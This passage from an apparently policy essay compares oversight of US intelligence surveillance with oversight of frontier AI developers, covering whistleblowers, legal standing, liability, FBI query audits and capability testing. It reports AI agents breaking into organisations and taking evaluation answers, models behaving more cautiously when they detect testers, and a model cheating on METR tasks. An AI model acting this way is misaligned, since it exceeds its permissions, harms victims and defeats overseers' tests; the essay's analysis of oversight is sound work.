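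The evidence from Michigan is closer to an experiment, because in 1985 the state legislature repealed a ban on non-compete clauses, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform. In a 2009 study of patent records, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors in Michigan then changed employers about 8% less often, relative to inventors in other states without enforceable non-competes. The effect was larger for people with specialised skills, which would include most frontier AI researchers.

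AI staff change jobs often. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept about 80% of its recent hires for two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. These estimates predate Meta's hiring campaign that summer, in which it reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million, so they may understate current movement.

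At least eight of the first 20 signatories listed on the *Pacing the Frontier* website had previously worked for a different frontier developer. They include John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines, and Shengjia Zhao, who left OpenAI to become Meta's chief scientist for AI. The 20 are a rough sample of senior researchers, who probably get more offers than other staff, so the share across the industry is likely to be lower.

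Staff outside California may have less freedom to switch employers. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some staff in Britain under non-compete agreements of up to a year, on full pay. Anyone who waits out a full year will know little about the models their old employer is testing by the time they start a new job.

### What people take with them

People who switch employers may use their general skills and their memory of what worked. They can also compare the two companies' practices, such as how each tests for dangerous capabilities, and tell whether one is careless, which is hard to judge after working at only one. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. Without revealing any technical secrets, he told outsiders that OpenAI's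 safety work needed a closer look.

Safety practices may also spread when employees switch companies, although this is hard to separate from the effect of companies publishing their practices. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, published its first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Staff who knew people at several companies probably made this easier, but anyone could read Anthropic's document online.

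Employees who switch employers may not take documents, code or specific trade secrets with them. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files before he left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 to start a company that Uber bought. Uber settled the resulting lawsuit with shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

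A hiring company has to be careful, but it is not automatically liable for what its recruits did. When xAI accused OpenAI of poaching staff to get its secrets, a federal judge dismissed the first complaint in February 2026 because xAI had alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct. Companies also cannot use confidentiality agreements to get around California's ban on non-competes. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court threw out confidentiality terms so broad that they would have permanently barred a former employee from working in his field.

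Within these limits, a former employee can tell an overseer in general terms how a team made decisions and which records are worth requesting. If they suspect that the company broke the law, they can disclose even a trade secret to a regulator in confidence. They should not keep a copy of the test results in case somebody asks for it, because a regulator can demand the original from the company.

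### Movement inside the secrecy rules

Intelligence staff change employers too, but many of them go to contractors that work for the same agencies. In 2010 the *Washington Post* counted about 854,000 Americans with top-secret clearances and estimated that 265,000 of them were contractors. An officer who joins a contractor often keeps the same clearance, has the same duty of silence and may sit in the same building. Snowden worked for the CIA and then for two NSA contractors, Dell and Booz Allen Hamilton. He saw more of the system in each new job, but he could not lawfully tell any outsider what he had learned.

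Intelligence staff move between agencies and work with allied services, but these organizations all have similar secrecy rules, so knowledge spreads among them and little of it becomes public. Intelligence staff also have fewer chances than AI developers' employees to compare employers, because no competing American agency does the NSA's work under looser secrecy.

The public learned of the bulk phone-records programme only because Snowden broke the law. One could take from this the lesson that overseers of secretive organisations will hear nothing useful from insiders until one of them commits a crime. The silence had three conditions:

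- revealing the programme was a crime;
- the duty of silence continued after people left;
- the employers most likely to hire them worked under the same rules.

Among AI developers in California, the first condition is mostly missing, the second holds only for confidential information, and the third does not hold for work outside government contracts, so the lesson does not carry over. An overseer of AI developers can lawfully learn a lot from people who have recently left, and should talk to them routinely instead of waiting for one to come forward. Something could still go unreported for a long time, as the 2023 hack did, but usually because of money or loyalty, or because few people knew.

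### What can still keep people quiet

Equity is probably the strongest pressure on AI staff, and intelligence officers have nothing like it. OpenAI no longer threatens to take back vested shares, but employees who leave or lose their jobs normally forfeit their unvested ones. A private company can also decide who may sell shares and when. Anthropic has less of this power now that its shares trade on the Nasdaq, although early holders often must wait some months to sell. Its employees still have a financial reason to avoid saying anything that would lower the share price. SB 53 lets an employee sue over retaliation, but Luskin notes that it does not specify back pay or damages, and no whistleblower law compensates someone for a fall in the value of their shares.

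The federal bill would not offer rewards either. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, but only for violations of securities law. An employee who gave an AI safety warning about something legal would receive nothing under that programme.

Developers are also restricting what each employee can see. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff had to check whether a colleague had been admitted to some projects before discussing them in a shared office. The company had good reason to fear theft, since foreign governments want its models. But under these limits, fewer people would notice a problem, and each person who leaves knows less. Delaney and Acharya warn that strict security could put off researchers used to Silicon Valley's open culture, and they think security clearances for key personnel might be appropriate.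 An overseer could ask a company to exempt its safety staff from the limits, so that at least one group can look into every project.

Former employees of AI developers can be especially valuable when they work for an overseer. In 2024, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People like them know which questions a developer would find awkward. But they may also have friends at the company, own shares in it, or hope to return to a much higher salary.

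Intelligence overseers also rely on former insiders, but financial conflicts of interest are worse in AI. An assessor's shares in a former employer may rise if a risky model passes its test, whereas an ordinary government pension does not grow when an agency expands its surveillance. Federal law makes it a crime for government officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies, but it does not cover the staff of a private assessor. A legislature that requires audits could apply a similar rule to auditors, and would have to decide whether to make them sell their shares or only disclose them. Disclosure would not remove the temptation to pass a risky model, but requiring auditors to sell could drive away people who have seen how a developer's tests work.

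## Harms without identifiable victims

People harmed by an organisation can alert its overseer, just as employees can. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called this "fire alarm" oversight and contrasted it with "police patrols", in which overseers look for violations without waiting for a complaint. They argued that Congress was not neglecting its job when it relied on alarms, since other people then did most of the watching with little effort from Congress.

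Alarms can mislead, however. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, note that people complain when an official wrongly denies them something but not when the official wrongly grants it. Similarly, a chatbot user who is refused harmless help may complain, but one who gets help with a weapon probably won't, so an overseer that only counted complaints would push developers to be more permissive. Cameron and Gordon also warn that people with extreme views can raise so many alarms that nobody listens, and that an alarm is of little use if the listener can't easily check it. Even a true alarm may go unanswered. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied 13 million public comments on proposed federal rules and found that members of Congress respond selectively.

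All this assumes that somebody knows about the harm. It helps to separate harms by who is in a position to complain:

| Who could complain | Surveillance | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A known victim | A defendant whom prosecutors tell about intercepted evidence | A family whose child died after confiding in a chatbot |
| An unknowing victim | Someone whose emails the NSA collected | An organisation that AI agents entered unnoticed |
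| Nobody yet | People whose stored data a future government might misuse | Everyone whom a future AI catastrophe might kill |

Most people harmed by surveillance do not know it, and the law helps keep them from finding out. Police who wiretap a criminal suspect must normally tell the suspect within 90 days of finishing. FISA requires no such notice unless the government intends to use the evidence in a legal proceeding. Disclosures by journalists and Snowden, rather than complaints from the people under surveillance, led to the main reforms.

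AI harms to identifiable victims have already reached courts and legislators, though too late to help those victims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued the company over a school shooting, alleging that it failed to report the killer's violent activity on ChatGPT. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* describes a California bill that would have let parents sue over chatbots that harm children. The governor vetoed it in October 2025 but signed another, SB 243, that lets injured people sue the operators of companion chatbots.

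When AI agents break into computers, the victims may not know. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. If so, the patients have no way of finding out for themselves. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations. SB 53 does not require developers to tell the organisations their agents entered, though a legislature could impose that duty. State data-breach laws mostly require the organisation that holds the records to warn people, but it may not know that anyone got in.

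### Clapper and the need for an injury

People who don't know they have been harmed rarely get far in American federal courts, because a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that is actual or imminent. A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued to stop Section 702 on the day it became law in 2008. They regularly phoned and emailed people abroad whom the government was likely to watch. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing.

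Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". He found the plaintiffs' fear too speculative because five things would all have to happen:

1. the government would target their foreign contacts;
2. it would use Section 702 and not some other power;
3. the FISA court would approve its procedures;
4. the interception would succeed;
5. the plaintiffs would be parties to the intercepted conversations.

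Even if each of the five steps had a 90% chance, all five together would have only a 59% chance for any one conversation. But the plaintiffs had many conversations. If the government had a 5% chance of intercepting each of 100 conversations, independently of the others, it would have a 99% chance of intercepting at least one. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the government was very likely to intercept at least some of the plaintiffs' communications. It had the motive and the technology. Under an older law, it had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one plaintiff's client. The FISA court had approved all but two of the 1,676 applications it received in 2011, and the government had withdrawn those two.

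Breyer also argued that courts had never required certainty. He asked whether a court would deny standing to homeowners who said an unlawful dam might flood them because the risk was only 60% rather than 90%. The majority conceded in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough, but said the *Clapper* plaintiffs did not meet that standard either. Since 2014 the Court has treated "substantial risk" as an alternative to "certainly impending" harm.

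The plaintiffs also argued that the surveillance was already harming them, because they avoided some calls and would have to travel to hold sensitive conversations in person. Alito replied that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come. He also rejected a suggestion that the government could tell the judge in private whether it was listening to the plaintiffs, because a terrorist could then file a lawsuit to find out whether he was being watched. That is a serious reason not to tell some victims of surveillance about it, but it doesn't apply to a hospital whose records an AI agent has copied, since telling the hospital wouldn't alert an enemy.

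Alito denied that the ruling put Section 702 beyond review. He said the government had to notify anyone against whom it used evidence from this surveillance, and they could then challenge it. But prosecutors had not been giving defendants that notice, and the first one received it in October 2013, eight months after the decision. Snowden's leak did more to reveal who had been affected. The Verizon order he disclosed covered the American Civil Liberties Union's own calls, so in 2015 an appeals court accepted that the group had standing to challenge the phone-records programme.

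The lesson that outsiders cannot rely on victims to challenge a secretive organisation therefore also applies, in modified form, to break-ins by AI agents. The victims may be just as unaware as those of an intelligence agency, but a law can usually require the developer to notify them. Notification does not help when nobody has been hurt.

### A risk that has not hurt anyone

Suppose a company runs a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The model would cause an average of ten deaths a year, but in almost every year nobody would die, so there would be no grieving family and no plaintiff.

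If all the deaths were in the United States, each American's yearly risk would be about 1 in 34 million. A small individual risk doesn't always defeat standing. Breyer cited a 2006 case in which an appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule added about 1 in 200,000 to each member's lifetime risk of skin cancer, but the group had nearly half a million members, so the rule could be expected to give two to four of them the disease. A group the same size would lose an average of one member every 68 years to the hypothetical AI model. Even that average is misleading, because the AI disaster would kill thousands of members at once or none, rather than occurring in separate cases as cancer does.

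Breyer also relied on *Duke Power* (1978), which let people living near a planned nuclear plant challenge a law that limited its liability for accidents. That precedent is of limited help with AI, because the Supreme Court based its decision on the plant's everyday effects, such as small emissions of radiation, and left open whether the chance of an accident would have been enough on its own. An AI model in a data centre may have no such effects on the people it endangers.

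Even if someone could sue afterwards, the company could not pay for all the harm. At $13 million per life, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation has used, the disaster would cost $13 trillion, and the model's expected harm would be $130 million a year. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year. A safeguard that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm to the public by $65 million a year, but the company's expected loss by only $250,000. A company that cared only about money would not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Larger companies have more to lose, but even Anthropic, which the market valued at about $2 trillion when it listed, could pay for less than a sixth of such a disaster.

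According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's leaders have compared AI safety to road safety, which improved through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, not by stopping people from driving. The comparison fits many harms from chatbots. But road engineers could learn from tens of thousands of deaths a year, each with a known victim, while society could study a single catastrophe only after failing to prevent it.

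### What can stand in for a victim

A state can sue over a public nuisance without having been harmed itself, but a private person can sue only if the nuisance harmed them in a way it didn't harm everyone else. American courts have long treated storing explosives in a crowded city as a public nuisance, so a danger can be a public nuisance before it harms anyone.

The state also doesn't have to say who will be hurt. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to clean up lead paint in older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. The ten cities and counties that brought the case did not have to prove which child each company had poisoned. In *People v. OpenAI*, the state argues that internet users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. The plaintiffs in *Clapper*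 failed with a similar argument, but federal standing rules do not bind California state courts, where that cost can count as part of the harm to the public.

Critics say public nuisance is so vague that judges end up making policy. The Oklahoma Supreme Court agreed in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. The objection is weaker against California's case, because running unsafe tests is more like storing explosives than selling a product. But a judge would still have to weigh an uncertain danger against the value of the research. Delay is another problem. The lead paint case took 19 years from filing to settlement, and most of the paint had already been on the walls for decades when the case was filed.

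Legislators can avoid some of this by writing duties that a company can break without hurting anyone, as a driver can break the speed limit. SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework works this way. Letting private groups enforce such duties is harder. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that breaking a federal statute does not by itself give anyone standing to sue for damages in federal court. Thousands of people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists lacked standing because the company had not sent those files to anyone. In 2004, California voters limited private suits under the state's Unfair Competition Law to plaintiffs who had lost money or property. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on public officials, who must learn of the breach. The duty also covers only what legislators, or the developer that wrote the framework, thought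 of in advance.

Near-miss reporting helps reveal dangers that nobody thought of. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The US government responded by setting up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

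A near-miss reporting system for AI would have to define a near miss, and the Hugging Face attack showed how easily a definition can leave one out. If the definition is too broad, officials will have thousands of trivial reports to read. Developers also have less reason to be candid than pilots, who may die in the next crash. A developer's report may mainly help the people who sue it. A legislature could waive penalties for prompt reports, keep victims' right to compensation, and punish concealment heavily.

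### Charging companies for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe, because the company would be bankrupt or the courts would no longer be working. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

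In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would then receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

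That figure may be too low, because the company pays the $2 billion only if the smaller harm happens and the victims win. If it expected both in one deployment out of ten, it would treat the risk as costing $200 million, and the jury would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. As near misses become rarer, each award must be larger, and eventually the company can't pay that either.

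Weil admits there are legal obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. The multiple in his example is 200, but the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it could not remove the constitutional limit on the multiple.

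A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Choosing 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the award by 90%. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury will know more because it has seen how the system failed. He is right about the jury, but it would need a specific figure to set the award, while a regulator could require a cheap safeguard without deciding which figure was correct.

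For companies too small to pay damages, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with coverage that grows with what a model can do. A developer that could not get insured or raise enough money from investors could not deploy the model. This would at least stop a small company with nothing to lose from taking a huge risk. But California does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so the state would have to change that rule too. Insurers also may not cover a catastrophe at any price.

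Weil accepts that his plan fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller harm first. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also agreed that companies might prevent such warning shots without doing much about the larger danger. He would base the award on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", would be a difficult test because someone it harmed would have to sue, and a jury would have to decide how likely a similar escape was to end in a catastrophe.

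### The harm surveillance does to everyone

Surveillance arguably harms everyone too, because people who think they are being watched avoid reading or saying lawful things, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The Supreme Court refused to treat this effect as an injury in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about Army data-gathering, and relied on that decision in *Clapper*. The effect was also hard to measure for decades, since nobody can count what people didn't say.

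In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) measured part of this harm. He tracked views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014. After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, the articles' combined average monthly views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Using a statistical model that accounted for earlier trends, he estimated an immediate drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May.

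This is good evidence that something changed that June, but it cannot show how many people surveillance frightened. Everyone had access to the news about the NSA, so Penney had no true control group and compared the articles with other Wikipedia pages instead. He counted page views rather than readers, and wars also affect how many people look up terrorism. His first model found no significant change in the long-term trend, so his later claim of a lasting effect is less certain than the sudden drop. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little below the midpoint.

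Penney's results support part of the reply. Surveillance can harm people whom no agency singles out, and a court that requires an individual victim will miss that harm. But researchers could count the drop in page views after readers in his study heard about the surveillance, whereas an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened produces no similar data.

### When an overseer has to patrol

An overseer can mostly rely on known victims to raise the alarm, provided that they can sue and officials read their complaints. It should require developers to notify organisations that their AI agents break into, and check samples of the developers' logs to see whether they do. If a harm would be too large to compensate or reverse, and nobody outside the company would notice the danger in time, the overseer has to inspect test records and safeguards routinely, even when nothing seems wrong.

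Patrols cost money, which is why McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators preferred alarms. But Congress must watch hundreds of agencies and programmes, while there are only a few frontier AI developers. A team of 20, like those the Federal Reserve has had at the largest banks, would cost $6 million a year at $300,000 each, including overheads. The invented model's expected harm is $130 million a year, so the team would pay for itself by reducing the risk by 5%. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, the team would cost more than it could save on that danger alone. Since nobody knows the true risk, a legislature could start with a small team at each developer and enlarge it if the inspectors find safeguards that don't work.

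## Judging capabilities instead of legal violations

Reviewers of American surveillance mostly look for unlawful searches. For each search, they usually have a record, a rule to compare it with and someone to ask about it. An overseer of AI developers also has to judge whether a model could do serious harm and whether its safeguards would hold. Past records help with that judgment but can't settle it, because the harm hasn't happened yet.

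### How lawyers score FBI searches

Until Section 702 lapsed, the FBI received the communications of 3% to 4% of the program's targets, and agents could search them for an American's name, phone number or email address. An agent had to be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search would find some, and choose terms that would not pull in much else.

For years many FBI agents misapplied this standard. In 2018 the FISA court found that the FBI and the Justice Department had no common understanding of it, and that the FBI, unlike the CIA and the NSA, did not require staff to record why a search about an American was justified. The FBI began to require written reasons in 2019, but serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. Some agents misunderstood the standard, and others searched Section 702 data by accident because the software included it unless they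 opted out. The FBI reversed that default in 2021. From April 2024 an FBI lawyer had to approve each search about an American in advance, and lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division checked every one afterwards.

DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) gives the results for the first year under those rules:

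| Searches that the lawyers checked | Number | Improper | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those the FBI labelled as about Americans | about 9,089 | 127 | 98.6% |
| A random sample of those labelled as not about Americans | 498 | 4 | 99.2% |
| Others labelled as not about Americans, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 | 98.6% |

Of the 127 improper searches about Americans, 68 failed the legal standard, and most of the rest lacked a lawyer's approval. Of the 68, 37 were typing errors, which fail the standard because an agent has no reason to think that a misspelt name will turn up foreign intelligence. Another 13 were mostly searches where agents left out a limit they had agreed to, such as searching only one type of case. The other 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. Counting only those 18 as violations would give a compliance rate of 99.8%.

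The rules can also change. One employee ran 43 of the 149 improper searches in the last row while looking for spam to mark as irrelevant. The FISA court approved new procedures in September 2024 that allow such searches.

The inspector general did not check the lawyers' labels, and other official figures do not independently confirm them. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, puts compliance at 98.5% for a shorter period, and a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), puts it at 98.9%. But all three rates depend on reviews by the same division, which also represents the government before the FISA court. Still, the division's lawyers have a long record of finding and reporting FBI violations, so there is no particular reason to think they were lenient.

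A high compliance rate can still leave many violations. An earlier edition of *Section 702 By the Numbers* reported 96% compliance in an FBI audit of its riskiest searches. If 4% of the roughly 204,000 searches about Americans in 2022 had been improper, that would be about 8,200. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, gave a similar estimate of 8,000 in its *FISA Section 702 Issue Brief* (2023).

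The number of violations later fell largely because agents searched much less. The FBI counted almost 3 million searches about Americans in the year to November 2021, a total inflated by one investigation of foreign hackers. Three years later, it counted 5,518. At the 2021 volume, even a compliance rate of 98.6% would have meant more than 41,000 improper searches. The number of searches has since risen by about a third, to 7,413, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

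### Searches missing from the count

These rates cover only searches that the FBI recorded. Its main search system had a filter that let agents pick people from a list of those in contact with a target and read their messages. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, explains that nobody at first regarded using the filter as a separate search. The Justice Department's lawyers, who had no access to the system, learned of the filter in August 2024 and decided that using it did count as a separate search.

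By then nobody could check the earlier uses, because the system had not recorded them. The lawyers reasoned that most had probably met the legal standard, since the filter only narrowed a search that an agent had already run. But any that concerned Americans had probably lacked the required approval. If there were 1,000 of these in the year the inspector general studied, and none had approval, the compliance rate would drop from 98.6% to 88.8%, even if there was a good reason for every one. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year with a record of each use.

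Campaigners often quote another figure, 278,000 improper searches, from a FISA court opinion of April 2022, but there is no clear total to compare it with. Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* quotes the judge as describing searches of "raw FISA-acquired information", which can include material from ordinary FISA wiretaps as well as Section 702. Fox News reported that all 278,000 searches targeted US citizens and took place in the year to November 2021, whereas Common Dreams (2023) reported that they took place "in under two years". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which summarises court cases, says only that the government found them when it evaluated the FBI's searches.

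The safest reading is that, by April 2022, government reviewers had found more than 278,000 improper searches of FISA data. This is a total number of searches, not a yearly rate or a number of people. Dividing it by the yearly number of Section 702 searches about Americans would also be wrong, since the two counts may cover different data and periods. Agents could run thousands of searches at once, so a single bad decision could add thousands of violations. In one case, someone searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

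### What a capability evaluation measures

A developer's safety framework usually sets a threshold for each kind of catastrophe it covers. The threshold is the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and the developer runs capability evaluations to find out whether the model has reached it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

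OpenAI had tried to measure that kind of help in a trial published in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned them to work on tasks involved in making a biological weapon using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Answers from participants with GPT-4 were more accurate, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial did not show that GPT-4 helped, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the design is still good because it compares what people can do with the model to what they can do without it.

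Testers can prove that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it once. Failed attempts are less conclusive, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or the wrong tools. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could not rule that out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards in May 2025. A Justice Department lawyer who can't tell whether an FBI search was improper has no similar reason to label it a violation.

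### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers try 300 times to get a model's help with a weapon, and its safeguards hold every time. If the safeguards failed in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence.

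If testers run *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%, and a 1% failure rate would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million attempts. Testers would need about 3 million clean trials to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million. The real rate may be far below the limit, since perfect safeguards would also produce 300 clean trials, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

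The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote only 30 different requests and reworded each one ten times, they might have little more information than from 30 trials, and the limit would be nearly 10%. Attackers can also keep trying. If safeguards fail 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

The trials must also resemble real use. The Justice Department randomly sampled 498 searches that agents had actually run, so the 0.8% violation rate it found is a fair estimate for searches of that kind, though the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 2%. AI testers usually have to invent their requests, and a model may respond differently to a test. A model whose safeguards fail in 0.1% of tests but 2% of real attempts would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials, and would then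 fail about 20,000 times in a million real attempts.

There is some evidence of such differences. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models don't, which makes the problem harder to detect.

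Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that they are looking. That would bring AI testing closer to the review of FBI searches. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling works for failures that are already fairly common, but a sample of past conversations is unlikely to include the first catastrophic failure.

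Test results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. The paper recommends that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on and automatically withdraw the finding when those conditions change.

### When the scoring rule decides the answer

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the cheating was treated another way.

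METR did not consider these estimates robust. It had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. OpenAI has since released a newer model. But if a law had required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would have depended only on the scoring rule.

A company choosing a model to write software should count cheating as failure, because it wants the work done. A safety overseer has more reason to care about the cheating itself, because the ability to cheat on a test can be dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, took answers to an evaluation. But a model that exploits a flaw in a 200-hour task hasn't shown that it could do 200 hours of work. An overseer should therefore ask for the result under each scoring rule and for records of the runs in which the model cheated.

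Scoring FBI searches also involves choices about typing errors, spam and filters. But an overseer can see how each choice changes the total, because the lawyers gave a reason for every violation. If a developer publishes only one overall score, an overseer can't see the choices behind it.

### Does the surveillance work?

Intelligence overseers have sometimes assessed whether a programme works as well as whether it is legal. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the phone-records programme in January 2014, it asked whether the programme had changed the outcome of investigations. The Board held classified briefings and studied the government's examples, but could not identify one investigation of a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown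 terrorism suspect. He was not involved in planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the Board's five members recommended ending the programme.

OpenAI's biology trial compared people with and without GPT-4 for the same reason. An organisation can easily show that it uses a tool, or that a tool produces impressive results, but showing what would have happened without the tool is much harder.

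PCLOB's staff had weaker evidence of effectiveness in 2026. They reported that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information the NSA gathered under Section 702. That shows that officials relied on the programme, but not what they would have missed without it. The staff also cited threats that searches about Americans helped stop, though the public can't check most of those cases. The Board had lost its quorum by then and never voted on the report.

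Eddington (2026), in *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive*, accepts only one case as well-documented and independently corroborated proof that Section 702 helped prevent an attack on American soil. In that case, in 2009, the NSA intercepted an email in which Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway, asked for advice about explosives. Eddington works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and opposes renewing Section 702 without reforms. His test is too narrow for a programme that also deals with hackers and foreign governments, but he is right that outsiders can't verify claims about classified cases.

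### Rules that AI developers can break

AI developers can break the law too, for example by failing to follow the safety framework that SB 53 makes them publish. If a company promised twelve tests before each release and ran eleven, an inspector could find the violation by comparing the company's records with its framework, much as a lawyer checks the record of an FBI search against the rules.

The inspector would learn less from this about whether the model was dangerous. California lets the developer choose its own thresholds, so a company could write a weak framework and comply with it fully. Ziosi and her colleagues see SB 53 partly as a way to generate evidence for better policies later. That is a sensible aim for a first law, but full compliance cannot yet show that a model is safe.

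The European Union's rules are broader because its AI Act defines the "systemic risk" of the most capable models to include harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A serious incident can also be a breach of EU law that protects those rights, such as the ban on discrimination. A provider in Europe therefore can't treat a model as acceptable just because it can't help people make weapons.

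An auditor can ask both kinds of question. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, so that audits do not turn into a "checkbox exercise". But as Krywko points out, there is still no agreement on what a rigorous AI audit involves.

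### When one question replaces the other

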